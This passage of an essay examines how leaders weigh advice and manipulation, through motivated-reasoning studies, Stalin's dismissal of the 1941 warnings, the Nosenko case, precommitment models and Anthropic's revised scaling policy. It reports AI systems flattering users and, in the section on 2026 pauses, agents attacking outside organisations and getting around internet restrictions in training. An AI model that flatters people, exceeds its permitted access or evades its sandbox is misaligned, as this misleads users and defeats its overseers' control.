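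Requiring politicians to justify their judgements did not help either. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, told some participants that they would have to justify their evaluations. Citizens then relied less on their prior attitudes, while councillors relied on them more. Both groups worked harder at the information in a companion experiment, so the councillors seem to have used the extra effort to defend their existing views. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians are penalised for inconsistency in a way that other people aren't. They also mention a study in which American state legislators who received letters about the risks of making false statements later received fewer bad ratings from fact-checkers. Requiring politicians to get facts right may be more useful than requiring them to defend their positions.

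The two Danish papers use the same 2014 survey of councillors, so the second does not independently confirm the first finding. The councillors had nothing at stake in their answers, and the survey shows only their immediate response. Two of Baekgaard's co-authors, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they believe evidence eventually changes politicians' attitudes, because few can deny it for years and stay credible. That is too slow for a leader deciding on a release this week.

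Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), ran experiments on how policymakers, practitioners and researchers learn from evaluations of aid programmes. Participants changed their estimates more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. Both habits would put the head of a safety team at a disadvantage when bringing a disappointing but precise result.

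### How bad news stops arriving

So far the advice has always reached the leader. In an organisation, whether it does depends partly on how she treated the last person who brought some. An adviser who has found a fault will tend to report it if

chance that she acts on it × what the fix is worth to him > what speaking up costs him

Suppose an engineer rates the benefit of getting a problem fixed at 10 and expects a cold reception for reporting it, which he rates at 3. If his leader acts on 40% of such reports, the expected benefit of speaking up is 4, so he reports the problem. If a course in suspicion lowers that rate to 20%, the expected benefit falls to 2, and he keeps quiet. Because she never hears his warning, she never rejects it, and her record of handling advice looks no worse than before.

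Advisers risk nothing by agreeing with a habitually suspicious leader, so those who agree keep talking, and she comes to trust and promote them. After a few years she hears little disagreement, and she may take this as a sign that her policies have improved.

A leader could badly misread her advisers' silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test has a hidden fault, and each of five advisers, working independently, would notice a real fault 60% of the time. If they report every fault they notice, their silence lowers the chance of a fault to about 0.1%. If each reports only one in ten of the faults he notices, their silence lowers it only to about 7.5%. A leader who doesn't know how reluctant her advisers have become will think that five experts have cleared the test, and she will grow more confident. See and colleagues think confidence makes powerful people discount the advice they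 do hear.

There is little experimental evidence for this loop. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports that leaders who feel powerful talk more and that their teams then communicate less and perform worse, but only when the leader formally holds the post. One of its three studies put 106 students into 20 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest, according to Institute for PR's *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*. The collaborators' answers attribute all three studies to Gino, so the earlier caution applies here. The mechanism is plausible without these studies, but there isn't yet enough evidence to estimate the size of its effect.

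### AI systems that agree

Training can make an AI adviser as agreeable as a human adviser who is protecting a career. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to praise almost anything users proposed. OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its full release had liked it, and the company released it even though a few expert testers had said that something felt slightly off.

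Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. People became more extreme and more certain after talking to the agreeable chatbots, which they preferred and considered unbiased. They considered the challenging ones highly biased. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people surer that they were in the right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair it, and they trusted the flattering model more.

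None of these participants ran an organization, and their political views and quarrels differ from a decision about a model release. The bias ratings still count against habitual suspicion, because people were suspicious of whoever disagreed with them. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested also prepared people for an AI that mostly argued against their views. An executive who takes such a warning seriously might question a model closely when it criticizes her plan and relax when it calls the plan sound. Flattery wouldn't be among the hundred challenges in the earlier example, but it makes her surer of the policy before the next challenge.

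### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

Soviet archives opened after the Cold War hold an unusually full record of a leader refusing correction. David Murphy, a former CIA officer, used them for *What Stalin Knew* (2005). By the spring of 1941, Stalin had had several former heads of military intelligence shot and had dismissed another, Ivan Proskurov, who was known for speaking bluntly. On 20 March, Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a report on the German plans reaching his agents. One was fairly close to the real plan, with three army groups heading for Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. Golikov concluded that reports of an attack that spring were probably disinformation from the British or even the Germans. His report passed on the warning while agreeing with Stalin, whatever Golikov privately believed.

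Churchill sent another warning in April, and Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, sent several. On 17 June, the head of state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, forwarded a report from an officer in the German air ministry that preparations were complete and Germany could attack at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the officer a "disinformer", not a source. On the evening of 21 June, a German soldier crossed the border and said that the attack would begin in the morning. Shortly after midnight, Moscow ordered its frontier commanders to get ready but not to respond to provocations. The invasion began about three hours later, before many units had seen the order.

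Stalin had reasons to distrust the warnings of a German attack in 1941. Britain badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so he would have expected Churchill to warn him whether or not an attack was coming. When Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland in May, it looked like the start of a deal between London and Berlin. Several warnings had named dates in May that passed quietly because Hitler had postponed the attack. Barton Whaley argues in *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) that German cover stories also persuaded Stalin that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1999) goes furthest in presenting Stalin's suspicion of the British as reasonable given his experience.

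But a British plot could explain Churchill's letter much more easily than the warnings from an officer in Berlin, a spy in Tokyo and a deserter on the border. To dismiss them all, Stalin had to believe in a single plot behind them or find a separate excuse for each. He was also much easier to persuade that Germany wouldn't attack than that it would. Soviet intelligence in Berlin was relying on Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist who secretly worked for the Germans, and his reassuring reports went to Moscow along with the alarming ones.

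### Angleton and the defector in the concrete cell

James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, and he had good cause to distrust people. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer with whom he regularly had lunch in Washington, turned out to be a Soviet agent. There was also a precedent for elaborate deception in the 1920s, when the Soviet secret police invented a monarchist underground, known as the Trust, to lure its enemies into the country.

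In December 1961, KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected. He told Angleton that the KGB had agents inside Western services and would send false defectors to discredit him. This was what Begby calls evidential preemption, and it worked for years because anyone who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to confirm his warning.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. Tennent Bagley, who met him there, believed him at first but changed his mind after reading Golitsyn's file at headquarters. Nosenko defected early in 1964, weeks after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald and knew that the KGB had never used him. If Nosenko was a plant, the Soviet Union might be hiding a part in the murder. In April the CIA locked him up, first in an attic in Maryland and then in a windowless concrete cell built for him in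 Virginia. Officers gave him a polygraph test after deciding in advance to tell him he had failed. By the CIA's later count, he spent 1,277 days in confinement, and officers questioned him on 292 of them. He never confessed to being a plant. A new review by the CIA's security office found him genuine in 1968, and the agency released him and later employed him as a consultant.

Bagley never accepted this, and his *Spy Wars* (2007) makes a case that deserves an answer. Nosenko had lied about his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow, which he used to hurry the CIA into accepting him. He knew too little about work he claimed to have done. After the Cold War, former KGB men told Bagley that the defection was staged. The congressional committee that reinvestigated Kennedy's death also concluded in 1979 that Nosenko had lied about Oswald.

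Nosenko did lie, but his lies are weaker evidence that the KGB sent him than they look. A KGB officer who wanted to escape also had a motive to inflate his rank and invent an emergency, so such lies may be about as likely from a real defector as from a plant. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had once shared the doubts, compares the ways investigators had reasoned about the case. Those who looked for contradictions found many, but those who asked what the KGB would have had to give away to make the deception work found it implausibly much, since Nosenko's leads had helped to uncover dozens of microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and a spy among American troops in France. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was a real defector, as most historians have.

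When other Soviet sources vouched for Nosenko, the doubters decided those sources were plants too, so no such evidence could clear him. The same reasoning spread inside the CIA. Angleton's staff investigated dozens of its officers and damaged several careers without finding a mole, and in 1980 Congress authorised compensation for some of the victims. Murphy, who later wrote the book about Stalin, headed the division that held Nosenko. Angleton eventually warned French intelligence that Murphy himself might be a Soviet agent.

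People still disagree about how badly this hurt the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. The reaction against it also did harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet agents to Moscow starting in 1985, and most of them were executed. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Some critics think the memory of Angleton had made the CIA slow to suspect its own officers.

### The army that was not there

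The Germans should have been suspicious in 1944, when the Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted them to expect the main attack at Calais. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General Patton and supported the story with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. The most valued agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo and who reported to Germany on behalf of 27 imaginary informants.

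Three days after the landings, Garbo told his German handlers that Normandy was a diversion. He transmitted for about two hours, which should have let the British locate a real spy, but nobody in Germany seems to have asked how he had avoided detection. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and an SS armoured division that had orders for Normandy stayed near Calais. Historians disagree about how far the message caused this. There is less doubt that German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks in case of a second landing, and that Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross that summer.

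The Germans did check their agents' reports against one another, and the reports matched because the British controlled the whole network. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran it, revealed this in *The Double-Cross System* (1972). Comparing several agents' reports therefore gave a German analyst no independent confirmation. The reports also fit what many German commanders already expected, an attack at Calais, the shortest crossing. Being generally warier of spies would have helped. So would asking whether any two of the reports came from people who could not have been working together. That question might also have helped Stalin, whose sources were separate.

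### What chosen cases can prove

All three stories are famous because they ended badly for the person deceived or embarrassed an institution. Warnings that leaders rightly ignored rarely become famous stories, so these three can't show how often suspicion helps. To estimate Stalin's d′, a historian would need to count all the true and false warnings he received, including the false ones he was right to reject. Hindsight also makes the true warnings in each file stand out more than they did at the time.

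The causes are also hard to separate. Stalin badly wanted to avoid war in 1941, when his army was not ready for it, and a trusting man with the same wish might have dismissed the same reports. Golikov's caution is consistent with fear, but he may also have believed what he wrote. Proskurov was shot in October 1941, but he had been caught up in a purge of air force commanders, and there is no proof that he was killed for his earlier bluntness.

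Suspicion can fail to keep a leader from being fooled, and a single good case is enough to refute the common defence that it always does. Stalin distrusted nearly everyone but accepted the reports of a German double agent. Angleton spent hundreds of hours doubting Nosenko and very few doubting Golitsyn, even though the reason for doubting Nosenko was Golitsyn's prediction that the KGB would send false defectors.

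## Precommitments that resist pressure and precommitments that can be revised

A precommitment is a rule a leader adopts now that restricts what she may decide later. Unlike suspicion, which changes how she judges an argument, it limits what she can do even if the argument completely convinces her. It therefore blocks a manipulator, but it also blocks an engineer who has found a real fault in the rule.

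### Why anyone would tie their own hands

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Doctors and lawyers now use "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which someone asks others to overrule her later, as when a patient agrees while well to treatment she expects to refuse when ill.

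Ulysses knew who would try to persuade him, what they would make him want and when the danger would end, which is more than most leaders know. Even so, his plan would have stopped him from warning the crew about a reef they had missed, because they would have responded to his struggling by pulling the ropes tighter.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster warned that the idea of self-binding fits constitutions badly, because the people who write them mostly bind others. A company's pledge has a similar problem, because the executives who sign it bind their successors as well as themselves, and the board can usually release them all from it.

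*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives another reason to bind leaders in advance, one that applies even to a leader who is never tempted or fooled. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best choice is to protect them with dams. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could not build dams, they would not build there.

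A chief executive can face the same trap. If her sales team expects her to shorten safety tests whenever a release date is near, it will promise customers that date. When she has to decide, the team can correctly argue that its promise has made a delay expensive, and shortening the tests may be the best choice left. If everyone believes she can't shorten the tests, they will start testing earlier.

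### A person who expects both temptation and news

Neither argument settles how tightly to bind someone who will also learn something useful. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who expects both temptation and news. She has a sum of money, y, to divide between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. She doesn't yet know how much she will need to spend now, because a medical bill may or may not arrive. The number θ stands for that need and averages 1. Beforehand, she wants the division that gives the highest average value of

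θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the good that present spending and savings do her. When the time comes to choose, she will instead maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

Here β is at most 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. She judges her need correctly even when tempted, but she gives the future too little weight.

Her earlier self can influence the later choice only by removing options in advance. If β is 1, she should remove none, because she will respond well to what she learns. If θ, her need, never varies, she should leave only the best option, because she will have nothing new to learn. The conflict between commitment and flexibility arises because only she will know her need. If an outsider could verify it, she could write a rule that fixed the right amount for each level of need, and the conflict would disappear.

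A tempted person with need θ makes the same choice as an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8, a tempted person whose need is 1 spends as though it were 1.25, so her spending doesn't reveal whether she is needy or tempted. But if need never exceeds 1.5, a tempted person whose need is above 1.2 will want to spend more than any untempted person would. The rule should block that extra spending because it can't be justified.

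Amador and colleagues show that the limit should bind somewhat earlier, at a need θp that satisfies

θp ÷ β = average need among people whose need is θp or more

This sets the limit at the amount that would be right for the average person who reaches it. Suppose she has £100, her need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and U and W are logarithms. If β is 0.8, θp is 1 and the spending limit is £55.60.

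| Need (θ) | Ideal spending | Spending without a limit | Spending with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £33.30 | £38.50 | £38.50 |
| 0.75 | £42.90 | £48.40 | £48.40 |
| 1 | £50.00 | £55.60 | £55.60 |
| 1.25 | £55.60 | £61.00 | £55.60 |
| 1.5 | £60.00 | £65.20 | £55.60 |

Under this limit, she still overspends by about £5 when her need is low and spends £4.40 too little when it is greatest, but any tighter or looser limit would do worse on average. If temptation is stronger, the best limit is lower, such as £51.70 when β is 0.6. If β is 0.5 or less, she should fix her spending at £50 whatever the news.

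The rule sets a minimum on saving but no maximum, because temptation only pulls the saver towards spending. If she wants to save more than the minimum, she must have learned that her need to spend now is low, so there is no reason to stop her.

A single limit like this is the best rule if high needs don't become rare too quickly. With β at 0.8, the frequency of a need below θp must not fall by more than about 6% for every 1% rise in need. If it falls faster, she can do better by also forbidding some middling amounts. Some people then spend a little less and others a little more, but more of them spend less because lower needs are much more common.

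The argument for a limit also assumes that need has a maximum. Amador and colleagues mention a case in which needs have no upper bound, though very large ones are rare. If the very large ones are not too rare, the best rule is to have no limit. A leader who could face an emergency of almost any size should therefore be wary of a rule with no exceptions.

### When the persuader supplies the news

Amador and colleagues apply their result to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, but the result applies equally well to many leaders' rules. If a chief executive is always under pressure to release sooner, she can set a minimum testing period and leave herself free to test longer.

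The model doesn't allow for a persuader who changes what she believes about her need. Suppose someone with a need of 0.75 becomes convinced that it is 1.5. Without a limit, she spends £65.20, which is £22.30 too much. With one, she spends £55.60, which is £12.70 too much. The limit cuts her overspending by about 43%, but she would be better off with a stricter one. If her beliefs about her need were unrelated to the truth, she should fix her spending at £50 however weak her temptation, because freedom to adjust it would have no value.

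The freedom to spend less also stops being safe. Someone who persuades her that a need of 1.5 is only 0.5 gets her to spend £38.50 instead of £60, and the limit doesn't prevent this. Likewise, a minimum testing period protects a chief executive from a salesman who tries to rush her, but not from a rival who raises false alarms to delay her product. A persuader who can't get a leader to break a limit can also argue that it doesn't apply, for instance by calling a new model an update.

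Letting outsiders verify the facts helps against both temptation and deception, but only if they examine the facts directly instead of relying on a summary the persuader wrote.

### Five ways to write the rule

Rules differ in which error they let through, an unwarranted concession or a missed correction.

| Design | How a bad argument gets through | How a good argument gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Someone redefines the case or repeals the ban | It calls for any exception |
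| Condition fixed on observable evidence | Someone fakes or misreads the evidence | It rests on evidence nobody foresaw |
| Waiting period | The leader is still convinced when it ends | The decision can't wait |
| Supermajority | The persuader reaches enough voters | A minority blocks it |
| Review by people the persuader has not reached | He reaches them or chooses what they see | They don't understand the problem |

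An absolute ban suits decisions where a concession would be disastrous and an exception is almost never justified, such as giving one person sole control of a system that nobody else can switch off. For other decisions, such a ban tends to fail once an exception is clearly right, because people who have broken a rule for a good reason find it easier to break it again.

A waiting period gives persuasion time to fade. Most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded when they surveyed people again months later, but few decisions can wait that long, and the effect of good arguments may fade too. A delay of a week or two probably helps more by giving opponents time to answer the argument, if the leader shows it to them. The delay should apply only to steps that are hard to undo. For example, a leader should wait before publishing a model's weights, but not before halting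 a dangerous training run.

A supermajority requirement makes a change harder to pass and easier to block. On a board of nine, a persuader who wants a bad change needs five votes under simple majority and six under a two-thirds requirement. To block a good change, the persuader needs five votes against it under simple majority but only four under the two-thirds requirement. A supermajority requirement therefore makes sense when the existing rule is more likely to be right than a proposal to change it.

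Reviewers whom the persuader has not reached are protected much as Ulysses's crew were, who could not hear the Sirens. But the crew could not have heard a warning about a reef either, whereas reviewers can examine the evidence without meeting the person pressing for a change. The protection depends on how independent the reviewers are.

Any of these designs can include an escape clause, a stated condition or procedure for setting the rule aside. The clause works better if using it carries a penalty. Economists call deliberately wasting resources "money burning", and it can be useful because only someone with a strong reason will accept the waste. Amador and colleagues concluded that the best rule requires no money burning in some basic cases. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of their results, showing that money burning can be part of the best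 rule and can fall on the people with the greatest need. A leader might similarly have to publish her reasons and give up that year's bonus to override her testing rule.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have specified safeguards in place if evidence showed that a model had reached a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

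Anthropic had always allowed itself exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how they became broader. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

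Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, it promises to delay until it can match them. Otherwise it makes no promise to delay, though it will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

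Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. One company may also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

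In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says that declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company, because a pause would have followed. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of the threshold, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A rule that depends on evidence can therefore distort the evidence if the people it binds also do the measuring. Outsiders have more trouble seeing a distorted measurement than a decision to break the rule.

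He also believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because it set this as a public goal that many departments had to work toward. That is the benefit Kydland and Prescott described, since people prepared for a rule they expected the company to keep.

### Did competition wear the pledge down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collects the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues there that commitments are meant to be relied on when conditions are unfavourable. He adds that Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Oliver Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Eliezer Yudkowsky says that AI companies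 that promise to do something safe and expensive later nearly always back out when the time comes. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that he and others made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they should have.

The company's own explanations partly support the critics. Futurism quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

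But few of these critics think Anthropic should have followed the old policy exactly. Habryka calls it unworkable and says Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund compare the new policy with two ways of keeping the old pledge. Anthropic could have actually paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. Or it could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer an honest change, although they still worry that the company has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

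Between 2023 and 2026 the company learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, so changing what triggers a pause looks warranted. Dropping the pause, however, rests mainly on competition, which the company already knew about when it made the promise. Karnofsky writes that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. METR, the nonprofit that developed the idea of such policies with him, had already discussed in its first post about them what would happen if some companies slowed down while others rushed ahead.

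The company may still have been right to drop the pledge. People often underestimate pressures they have foreseen, and a mistaken pledge is still a mistake even if the company should have known better. But the critics have a strong argument that the company's situation changed less than its willingness to make the sacrifices the pledge required.

### Pausing without a pledge

Six months later, two companies paused some of their work although no published rule clearly required it. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describe a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which lasted until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that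 its own models broke into three organisations during faulty tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its top models. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

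These pauses support Karnofsky's preference for flexibility. Nobody had to show that a model had crossed a capability threshold before the pauses could begin. Anthropic's old policy might not have covered the incidents, since, as Williams and Freund note, it never listed cyber operations as a formal risk category. The pauses also show that stopping is possible despite competition.

However, the incidents were public and embarrassing, and some had victims outside the companies. A pledge matters most when only the company can see the danger, and these cases don't show what a company would do then. A company that pauses by choice also decides when to resume, while still under pressure to do so. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A few weeks without some training environments probably doesn't meet that condition.

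### Telling a warranted revision from a yielded one

When a leader drops a rule, outsiders can't tell just by watching whether she learned something or gave in, and she may not know herself. The most useful evidence is a record, made before the pressure came, of what would justify a change. Karnofsky has a private document describing when he thinks a company should pause alone, but nobody outside can compare it with what Anthropic does. He could leave a copy with a third party. He could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, which would let him keep the text private now and prove later that he had not altered it.

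The direction of past changes is also evidence of whether a company yields to pressure. Suppose we think it equally likely that a company revises its rules on their merits and that it revises them under pressure. Suppose also that a company that yields to pressure loosens its rules in 95% of revisions, while one that revises on the merits loosens them in half. Two loosenings in a row then raise the probability that the company yields from 50% to 78%. But if the first rules were too ambitious, a company that revises on the merits might also loosen them 80% of the time, and the same record would raise the probability only to 59%. Anthropic's record is more mixed than that, because version 3.0 also added duties to report on risks.

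The observer therefore needs the opinion of someone who knows whether the old rules were sensible, has seen the confidential evidence and has no stake in the outcome. The new policy provides for outside review of some risk reports and for an outside body to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Changing the policy itself requires only the board's approval, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

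The timing of a change is harder to interpret. A leader who drops a rule on the day it would first hurt her has probably yielded to pressure. Anthropic changed its commitment before it had to pause, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year. He counts the early date in the change's favour because waiting until the last moment would have taught other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. But he also writes that the leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so they could already see that the commitment might hurt the company.

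How Anthropic treats the replacement may be more informative. It now publishes safety goals in place of the pledge and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because the company missed it. It also keeps earlier versions of the policy online with the changes marked, and it had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Anyone can therefore check whether the company lowers a goal after missing it and, if so, whether it gives a reason that it could not have given before the miss.

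## Epistemic vigilance as an account of when to be open

Outsiders have to judge a leader's motives and reasons to decide whether she changed a rule on its merits. She has to judge the motives and reasons of any adviser who challenges her. According to the theory of epistemic vigilance, people make these judgments in ordinary life so that they can safely believe more of what others tell them.

### Why listeners need checks

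Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for managing the risk that others will misinform them. Sperber and colleagues worry more about dishonesty than ignorance, because other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. A listener normally wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to affect the listener, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one.

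If speakers misled people so often that listening did more harm than good, people would do better to stop listening. Speakers would then gain nothing by speaking, and communication would collapse. Since people talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can tell reliable messages from misleading ones well enough to benefit on the whole from listening.

Suppose a leader gains 1 point from believing a true message and loses 4 from believing a false one. If she believes everything, she gains on average from listening only when more than 80% of messages are true. If she accepts 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones, she gains when more than 67% are true. Even rough checks therefore let her listen to sources that a credulous person should avoid. How wary she should be depends on how often the source is right, just as her best threshold depended on the share of challenges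 that were warranted.

Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we also watch them, mostly without noticing, and more closely when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. Habitual suspicion is a poor substitute because it stays the same no matter whom we are dealing with.

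### Checking the speaker

A reliable speaker has to be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both depend on the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. A chief executive's head of sales may be her best source on what customers want but a poor one on whether a safety test is redundant, especially if his bonus is being decided that week.

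Judging people this precisely takes effort, so we often rely on a general impression. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated strangers' trustworthiness after seeing their faces for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who could look for as long as they liked. That shows how quickly we form an impression, but not whether it is right. A leader who relies on general impressions will tend to believe an adviser about everything or about nothing.

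### Checking the content

Sperber and colleagues distinguish accepting a claim because of who said it from accepting it because it is sound. If I tell you I have a seashell in my pocket, you have only my word for it until I show you the shell. A logical argument works partly like showing, because the listener can see for herself that the conclusion follows. For a leader, the equivalent is checkable grounds, meaning reasons or evidence she can verify without relying on the speaker's word.

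Listeners also compare a message with what they already believe. When the two conflict, they can reject the message or revise their beliefs to fit it. If a leader wrongly believes that her tests are sound, an engineer's accurate report that they are faulty will conflict with that belief, just as a false report would. The conflict is a good reason to look at the engineer's evidence, but it is little help in judging which of them is right.

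She may also miss the conflict. Some philosophers hold that we should interpret people so that as much as possible of what they say agrees with what we think is true. Sperber and colleagues object that this is a grudging form of trust, because the listener still decides what is true. If the engineer says that the test doesn't measure what everyone thought it did, a leader who listens this way may take him to mean that the test could be improved, which she already believed, and think she has accepted his point.

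Good arguments can overcome such resistance. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people solved a logic puzzle alone, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed it. People who had the wrong answer could evidently recognise a better argument when they heard one. However, anyone can confirm the answer to a logic puzzle once they see the reasoning, and few of a leader's decisions can be confirmed that way.

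### Gullible or stubborn by default?

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, takes the theory further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that tired or distracted people are more likely to believe nothing new than to believe whatever they hear, contrary to a common assumption. In his view, vigilance evolved to let people accept more, by giving them ways to recognise a good argument or a reliable speaker. Without those abilities, they fall back on what they already think.

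He compares this to diet. An animal that eats one kind of leaf needs few defences against poison, while an omnivore needs many, and those defences let it eat far more things.

Attempts at mass persuasion offer some support for this account. The fear of brainwashing that led William McGuire to study inoculation came partly from the Korean War, but only 21 of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived refused to go home. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and found that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on whom they chose in general elections. Both results show that people are hard to persuade, but not what happens when their vigilance fails.

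Sperber and colleagues discuss experiments that bear on this more directly. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people made-up statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that we believe statements at first and doubt them only later. But nothing of interest follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", this tendency disappeared.

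If Mercier is right, a leader who is too rushed to follow an argument is more likely to miss a correction than to be misled. A course that teaches her to stop engaging with arguments would add to that risk. Even so, people who do engage can be misled. Participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues paid attention and weighed what they read, but AI systems still moved many of them towards false or one-sided conclusions. People may also drop their guard with those on their own side. The essay *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group that doesn't welcome dissenters, whose members seem to have given up their usual vigilance and become reckless.

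### Do speakers do most of the work?

The philosopher Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that people look out for deception but argues that they are bad at detecting it. Across many experiments, people correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they had no bias toward either answer, that would be a d′ of only about 0.2.

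Looking away is one of the useless signs they rely on. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no difference between liars and truth-tellers, 5 found that liars looked away more, and 6 found that truth-tellers did.

Michaelian concludes that communication works mainly because most people are honest most of the time. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes every statement without checking will be right 90% of the time.

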